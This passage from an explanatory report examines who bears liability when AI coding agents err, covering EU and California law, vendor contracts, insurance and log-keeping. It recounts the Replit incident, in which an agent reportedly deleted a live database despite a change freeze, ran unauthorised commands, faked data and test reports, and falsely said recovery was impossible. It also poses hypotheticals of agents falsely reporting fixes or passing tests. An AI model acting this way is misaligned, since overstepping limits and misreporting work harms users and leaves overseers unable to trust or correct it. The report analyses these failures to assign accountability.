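Business losses therefore fall outside the directive, both because companies cannot claim and because purely financial loss does not count as damage. A sole trader is a natural person, but still cannot claim if they have lost only income.

An injured person will often have trouble proving how a program went wrong. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds, and if it doesn't, the court presumes the product defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A company that has kept the audit trails described earlier, including the agent's session and test output, can use them to show what it checked, but it may also have to disclose them if they show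 that the relevant test never ran.

One defense, which countries can rule out, is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. It would hardly help with the date bug, because a developer can find that bug by typing one date.

### Security duties on whoever sells the software

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, instead sets security duties in advance and lets authorities fine companies that neglect them. It applies to software and connected devices on the EU market, including the online services that a product needs to function. It would cover a phone app for making bookings, but normally not an ordinary booking website.

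The main duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that puts its name to the finished product. It has to assess the security risks, take care when choosing components from other suppliers, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones for a support period that is normally at least five years. These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A manufacturer that breaches the core duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

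None of these duties depends on whether a person or an agent wrote the code. If an agent wrongly reports that a security fix is live, the manufacturer still has to deliver a working one, though the false report might explain the delay. A vendor that sells a coding tool as installable software also has duties as its manufacturer. These cover the tool's security but don't require the vendor to guarantee every program that customers write with it.

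The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't compensate the victims of a breach, but it can help them sue. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes a product defective if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. The date bug would not trigger that presumption through the Act, because misreading a date is a fault in how the program functions and not, by itself, a security flaw.

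### Blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This covers both the vendor of a coding agent and the company that uses it.

The law stops defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't make anyone automatically liable. The person suing still has to establish a claim, such as negligence. The defendant can still dispute that its conduct caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's fault. A booking company could not argue in its defense that the agent chose the wrong date format on its own, but it could present evidence that it had tested the fix properly or that the vendor had concealed a known fault in the tool.

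The court decides how much checking is enough to avoid a finding of negligence. The vendors' terms could influence that decision because they record that the user knew the agent might be wrong. A company that merged a payment change without opening it would struggle to argue that the error was a surprise.

In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about 812 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had given him wrong information. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a death in the family, that he could apply for a reduced fare after his trip. The tribunal described the airline as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The case concerned a false statement to a customer, not faulty code,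 and the tribunal did not have to decide whether the airline could recover the money from a software supplier.

### Where disputes end up

Many disputes over coding agents are likely to leave no public judgment. Anthropic's commercial terms and both OpenAI agreements in the table above send most claims to private arbitration, where an arbitrator decides instead of a court. They also bar class actions, and few customers have reason to bring a claim alone when it is worth no more than a few months of fees. GitHub's general terms instead give jurisdiction to the courts in San Francisco, and consumers in the EEA can sue Anthropic in their local courts.

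Vendors can also settle a complaint informally. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's agent had deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and had then told him that he could not restore it, although the restore function did work. Replit's chief executive apologised publicly and promised a refund and a review of the incident. A refund is close to what a liability cap would allow, since both depend on what the customer paid for the tool, not on the value of the lost data.

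### When a faulty fix loses sales

Suppose the booking company is based in the EEA and pays €1,000 a month for Claude Code under Anthropic's commercial terms. The agent reports the date bug as fixed when it isn't. The company loses €50,000 in sales before anyone notices, and pays a contractor €5,000 to repair the code.

The company can't recover the €50,000, because the contract excludes lost revenue and profits. The contractor's bill is below the liability cap of 12 months' fees, here €12,000, but Anthropic could argue that hiring a contractor was a purchase of substitute services, which the contract also excludes. The company would first have to identify a promise that Anthropic had broken, and Anthropic's terms contain no promise of correct code or accurate reports. Neither the intellectual-property indemnity nor the product liability directive applies. The company will therefore probably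 bear the whole €55,000.

Evidence of fraud would improve its position, since courts are reluctant to let a company use a contract to excuse its own fraud. The false report would not normally be enough to show fraud, because fraud generally requires a person who knew that a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true, and nobody at Anthropic had seen the report.

If the booking company had instead hired a software agency that used the agent, the company could claim under their contract, in which the agency may have promised a working site. The agency would have no matching promise from Anthropic, so it could have to pay for the error itself. Anyone who sells software written with these tools takes on that risk unless their contract with the customer limits it.

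### When the same fault injures someone

Suppose the company also sells an app in the EU that reminds patients when their next injection is due, and that it released the app after the directive's new rules took effect. The app uses the same faulty date code. A patient due for an injection on 3 April gets a reminder for 4 March, takes the dose 30 days early and needs hospital treatment.

The patient can claim from the company as the app's manufacturer without proving that it was careless. An app that gives the wrong date for an injection is plainly less safe than patients are entitled to expect. The company can't rely on an "as is" clause in the app's terms, and the directive sets no upper limit on compensation. The company can't reduce the payment by showing that the vendor was partly to blame. A court may reduce it, however, if the patient was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a doctor's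 warning about the date.

It is less clear whether the patient could also claim from Anthropic. The directive makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the patient could argue that the agent's code was such a component. But the directive's introductory text excludes "the mere source code of software" from the meaning of a product. The company also gave the agent its instructions, and a component maker is not liable if the manufacturer's instructions or the design of the finished product caused the defect. The patient might argue instead that the coding agent is a defective product. A court would then have to decide whether the agent was unsafe by the directive's standard, and whether it caused the injury even though the company had the chance to test the code before releasing it.

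If a court held both companies liable, the patient could recover the full amount from either one. The app company's contract with Anthropic would not limit what Anthropic owed the patient.

Suppose instead that only the app company is liable and must pay the patient €200,000. The directive lets the company seek a contribution from another company that is liable for the same damage, but it protects only the injured person from contractual limits on liability. Anthropic's commercial cap expressly covers negligence and strict product liability. If Irish law, which governs here, upholds the cap, the app company could recover at most €12,000 from Anthropic, and it or its insurer would have to pay the other €188,000.

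## How should responsibility be divided between vendor and user?

Standard contracts leave the user with most of the losses from an agent's mistakes, and people who build, test and study these tools disagree about whether they should. The most convincing answer is to divide responsibility by step, so that each party answers for what it controlled and could easily have prevented. Vendors would then answer for more than they do now, mainly for what an agent can access and for false reports that the harness could have caught. Users would still have to make sure that the work does what they need.

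### The case for holding the user responsible

The user chooses the task and knows what harm an error would do. Anthropic can't tell whether a date function is for a student's exercise or an app that schedules injections, but the user can. The user also decides whether to accept the result. When someone who is free to reject a pull request merges it, the vendor has no part in that decision.

The nine vendors whose terms Treude compared all take roughly this position. The Linux kernel maintainers do too, but for a different reason. They deal with the contributor rather than the company behind the contributor's tool, so they want one person to answer for each change.

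This position assumes that users can check what they accept, which gets harder as agents produce more. Prince Kohli, who runs the software testing company Sauce Labs, reports in *AI Is Writing More Code Than Humans Can Review* (2026) that agents at the payments company Stripe ship more than 1,000 pull requests a week. If a careful review takes half an hour, 1,000 of them take 500 hours, which is full-time work for 12 or 13 people. A company that gave the job to two people could still put a reviewer's name on every change, but each change would get less than five minutes. The reviewers would have only nominal control, because they could refuse a change but wouldn't have time to find out whether they should.

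Vendors can reasonably reply to the company that it chose to produce that much code and could ask its agents for less. An employee whose manager sets the pace doesn't have that choice, so the company should answer for reviews it left employees no time to do.

### The case for holding the vendor responsible

The vendor trained the model and usually built the harness. It can also see failures across all its customers, while a developer who sees a failure once can't tell whether it is a fluke or a pattern.

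The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. Suppose 10,000 customers would each need two hours to separate their test data from their live data, or 20,000 hours in total. If the vendor could build the separation into its product in 2,000 hours, a tenth of the work, then by Calabresi's argument the vendor should bear the cost of accidents that the separation would prevent.

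For other errors, the same argument favors holding the user responsible. A vendor would have to guess what 03/04/2026 means on each customer's site, while the developer of the booking site can test it in a minute. The cheapest-avoider argument therefore supports making vendors liable for only some failures.

Kohli compares coding agents to driverless cars. California adopted rules, effective from 1 July 2026, that treat the company running a driverless car as its driver when the car breaks a traffic law. The comparison works well for an agent's commands, which take effect at once. It works less well for pull requests, because a developer, unlike a passenger, can test the result before anyone depends on it.

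### The case for dividing it by step

Pramin Pradeep, whose company BotGauge sells automated testing, argues in the StickyMinds article *AI Wrote the Code. Now It Broke. Who's Responsible?* that accountability must be shared among people, processes and tools. The danger is that sharing it this way leaves nobody who has to answer for a failure, which is the "many hands" problem again.

According to Treude, current contracts treat whatever an agent does as an extension of the user's intent, so delegating a job counts as using a tool. That worked for autocomplete, where the developer saw each suggestion before accepting it, but a developer who delegates a whole job may have approved only the initial request. Treude suggests dividing responsibility more exactly by attaching it to particular events: starting an action, approving a plan, carrying out a change, and merging or deploying it.

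Suppose the agent working on the booking site reports that 42 tests passed. If no tests ran, the failure was a false report, which the vendor's harness could have checked. If the tests ran but none used the customer's date, the failure was the decision to merge, which the developer's company made.

Models of responsibility like this are one of five parts of Treude's research roadmap. Another is building agents that can follow a project's rules, such as those in the instruction files many repositories already contain. A third is building tools that trace each change back to the prompts and tool calls behind it and call for more review of riskier changes. The fourth concerns the user's side of the session, including who is responsible when a prompt introduces a security risk or someone else's proprietary code. The last is fieldwork on whether developers understand the terms they accept, whether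 companies change their review and release processes, and whether the extra checking falls on staff who have no time for it. The roadmap sets out questions without testing any answers.

Dividing responsibility adds expense, because someone has to reconstruct who did what before anyone can assign the loss. A rule that the user always pays is cheaper to administer and easier to predict.

### Would vendor liability backfire?

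Opponents of vendor liability expect it to raise prices, restrict the tools and make users careless. These predictions are based on reasoning about incentives, and how convincing they are depends on how much liability the vendor bears.

Suppose one customer in 1,000 loses €50,000 each year through a fault the vendor must pay for. The vendor would have to charge each customer an extra €50 a year on average, plus a share of its legal costs. Without vendor liability, customers as a group bear the same losses, but they fall entirely on those affected by a fault. Unfairness between customers is a more serious problem than the higher price, because if everyone pays the same, a hobbyist with nothing to lose helps to insure a bank. Vendors could avoid this by selling higher levels of cover to customers who need them.

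A vendor that had to pay for every deletion might stop its agent from deleting anything, and some users would lose a feature they rely on. But users may want some restrictions, such as a default that keeps the agent away from live data. A vendor that is responsible only for unsafe defaults has no reason to ban deletion.

The best objection to making vendors pay for everything is that it would make users less careful. If Anthropic covered every wrong booking, the developer would have less reason to test the customer's date. Making users pay for everything has a similar problem, since a vendor that never pays has less reason to prevent failures. Dividing responsibility by step gives both sides a reason to be careful, provided that users can recover a loss only if they did their own part.

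Vendors also risk their reputations, but mainly when a failure becomes public. Kohli reports that a security researcher told the AI coding platform Lovable on 3 March 2026 that its apps were leaking customer data. HackerOne, which handles such reports, closed this one as a duplicate, and the flaw stayed open for 48 days until the researcher went public. Lovable first denied the problem, then blamed its documentation and later HackerOne.

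### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app Jason Lemkin was building for SaaStr, the community for software businesses that he founded. Replit provides the agent and hosts the app and its database. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin complained on 18 July that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and reports, and lying about a test.

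The agent then deleted a database of records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies, by SaaStr's count. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to proceed without human approval. When he questioned the agent, its reply described running unauthorised commands and "panicking" at empty query results, Fortune (2025) reported. The agent wrote that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin restored it using Replit's rollback function.

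Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". In the statement NDTV quotes, he promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened", in addition to the refund.

Replit then began giving each app separate databases for development and live use, a change that heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported would reach all users automatically. By 1 August the agent could read Replit's documentation, according to a product update by Palmer (2025), and on 5 September Replit (2025) announced a mode for planning work before the agent carries it out. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database and reads only a copy of it. SaaStr welcomed most of the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

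The three positions assign the fault differently:

| What went wrong | Why the user might be at fault | Why the vendor might be at fault | Who controlled that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could change live data | Lemkin put real records in an app he was still building | Replit used one database for both development and live data | Mainly Replit |
| The agent ignored the freeze | A written instruction is not a lock | Replit offered no lock | Replit |
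| The agent said recovery was impossible | Replit's documentation described the rollback | The agent had no access to that documentation | Replit for the claim, Lemkin for testing it |
| Work went on after the agent had faked data | Lemkin already had reason to distrust it | Replit promoted the tool to people who can't code | Mainly Lemkin |

The user's power to refuse a result did not help here. Lemkin could have rejected a pull request, but the deletion took effect before he could review it, and he had already forbidden it.

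His responsibility for the shared database is more debatable. SaaStr asked "Our fault?" and answered that its team never imagined that the preview and live versions shared a database. A professional developer would probably have checked. But Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" (building software by describing it to an AI) and promoted the service to people with no coding skills. The security executive Richard Bird, quoted in CPO Magazine, blamed Replit for adding such a basic protection only after 30 million users had signed up.

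Responsibility for the false claim about recovery is closer to evenly split. The Stack quotes Replit documentation that already described rollback as covering database changes, so Lemkin could have found the answer without the agent. He told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's claim.

The deletion is best treated as the vendor's responsibility, because only Replit could put a barrier in place for every customer. It started doing so within days, which suggests that the protection was affordable, although Replit's actual costs aren't public. But Replit shouldn't be responsible for everything. According to its documentation, users can now switch on manual editing of the live database, and a user who does that and deletes the wrong table is responsible for the mistake.

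### Rules that put a person's name on each change

The Linux kernel's contribution rules place strict responsibility on the user. Contributors add a "Signed-off-by" line to each patch, certifying that they have the right to submit it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. Submitters who use an AI assistant to fix a bug must disclose if nobody could build or test the fix.

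The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* says contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review.

The rules first shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, and they also asked contributors to mark AI-assisted patches with an "Assisted-by" tag. Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the maintainers dropped the requirement to declare AI use. If the submitter answers for everything, it arguably doesn't matter which tool they used. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, had defended the tag on the Linux kernel mailing list because he wanted to know when to review a patch as AI-assisted. But a contributor can leave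 the tag out, whereas anyone can see whether a patch has a sign-off.

Naming a responsible person doesn't give reviewers more time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* describes a reviewer who left that role because of the volume of poor AI-written patches. In August 2026 Kroah-Hartman, posting as gregkh (2026), announced that he would refuse AI-assisted patches to the kernel's "staging" drivers, where many newcomers start. He makes an exception for security fixes that the submitter has proved on the actual hardware. This moves the work of checking to the person who has the device and can test the fix most easily.

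A company can adopt a similar rule by requiring a named person other than the author to approve each change. Kohli argues that a name is useful only with evidence that others can check, as when a bridge engineer signs load calculations that another engineer can repeat. For the date bug, the sign-off could link to the exact commit and to a CI run that tests the date 03/04/2026. It should also record any conditions that must be met before the change is merged.

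A sign-off rule mostly determines who gets the blame unless the approver has the authority to delay a release. Kernel maintainers can turn down any patch, but an employee under a deadline often can't.

### Insurance

Insurance could spread losses that neither side can prevent cheaply, but companies can't assume they are covered. Kohli reports that since January 2026 the largest American framework for commercial policies has excluded harm linked to the output of generative AI. Insurers generally choose which standard exclusions to include, so a company's coverage depends on its own policy.

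General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it wouldn't normally pay for the booking site's lost sales, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code. A software agency that fears claims from clients needs professional liability cover, and should get written confirmation that it covers work done by an AI agent.

Insurers could also encourage better checks by charging companies less if they keep session logs and require tests before each merge, much as some insurers charge less for buildings with sprinklers. To set the discount sensibly, insurers would need records of what agents' errors have cost, and companies seldom publish those.

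### Who holds the logs after a failure

Someone who claims compensation usually has to prove what happened, so the outcome of a dispute can depend on who has the session log. Claude Code keeps it on the user's computer. With a hosted service like Replit, the agent and the database run on the vendor's systems, so the vendor is likely to have the fuller record. A user may have little beyond the chat and some screenshots.

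Public accounts of the Replit case disagree on details that a log could settle. SaaStr's account says that Lemkin's eleven warnings in capital letters concerned the freeze. In The Register's report, the remark about eleven warnings follows a description of the agent inventing a database of 4,000 fictional people. Pradeep, describing what appears to be the same case, says the agent fabricated records while trying to recover from the deletion, but The Register describes fake data before the deletion. The agent's talk of panic doesn't settle these details, because a model's explanation of its own behavior is generated text, just like its work reports.

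Lemkin bears more of the fault if the agent faked data before he lost the database than if it did so only afterwards, because the fake data would have given him a warning. A vendor that holds the only complete log can publish just the parts that help its case or settle quietly, and a user who holds the only copy can leave out the message in which they approved a deletion.

The EU's disclosure rules for product liability don't cover a business dispute over lost sales. Treude found that vendors' terms cover who owns prompts and output and how the vendor may reuse them, but leave open how to attribute responsibility across a whole session. A vendor could promise in its contract to keep complete session logs for a fixed period and supply them on request. If vendor and user each kept a copy of the log's latest hash, either could detect later changes to it.

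Vendors can be just as specific when they promise remedies. Under Replit's documented policy, customers have seven days to recover a live database they removed by mistake. Masad promised a refund and a postmortem only after Lemkin's posts had drawn wide attention, and a less prominent customer couldn't count on either.

### Duties that could be assigned now

Some duties are ready to go into contracts and company rules because an outsider can check whether someone has met them:

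| Duty | Who would hold it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agent from changing live data unless a person allows it | Vendor | Ask the agent to change a dummy record in the live database |
| Attach the command, exit code and commit to any claim that tests passed | Vendor | Compare the claim with the attached run |
| Supply the full session log on request, for a stated period | Vendor | Request one |
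| Provide a way to restore data that doesn't depend on the agent | Vendor | Restore a trial database |
| Name the person who approved each merge or release | User | Read the merge record |
| Include a test with each bug fix that fails on the old code | User | Run it on both versions |
| Keep a backup outside the tool | User | Restore it |

Some of these need exceptions. For example, a fault that appears only under heavy traffic may be impractical to reproduce in a test. In that case, the approver should record why the test is missing.

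A duty on users to "review carefully" is hard to enforce, because a two-minute approval can look the same in the record as a two-hour one. A duty on vendors to make their models honest is also hard to enforce, because the measured rate of false reports depends on the tasks and on how a false report is defined. Vendors can guarantee that a claim about a test run comes with a record of that run, even though they can't guarantee that an agent will never overstate its work.

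A contract could then make whoever neglected a duty pay for the losses that the duty would have prevented. If the booking company's agent reported 42 passing tests without attaching the test run, and the company lost sales because the tests had failed, the vendor would owe compensation. If the run was attached but the company merged the fix without a test for the customer's date, the company would bear the loss. If both had fulfilled their duties and an error still got through, the contract would need a default payer. For lost sales, the user is the better choice, because the vendor can't know how much a day of wrong bookings would cost.
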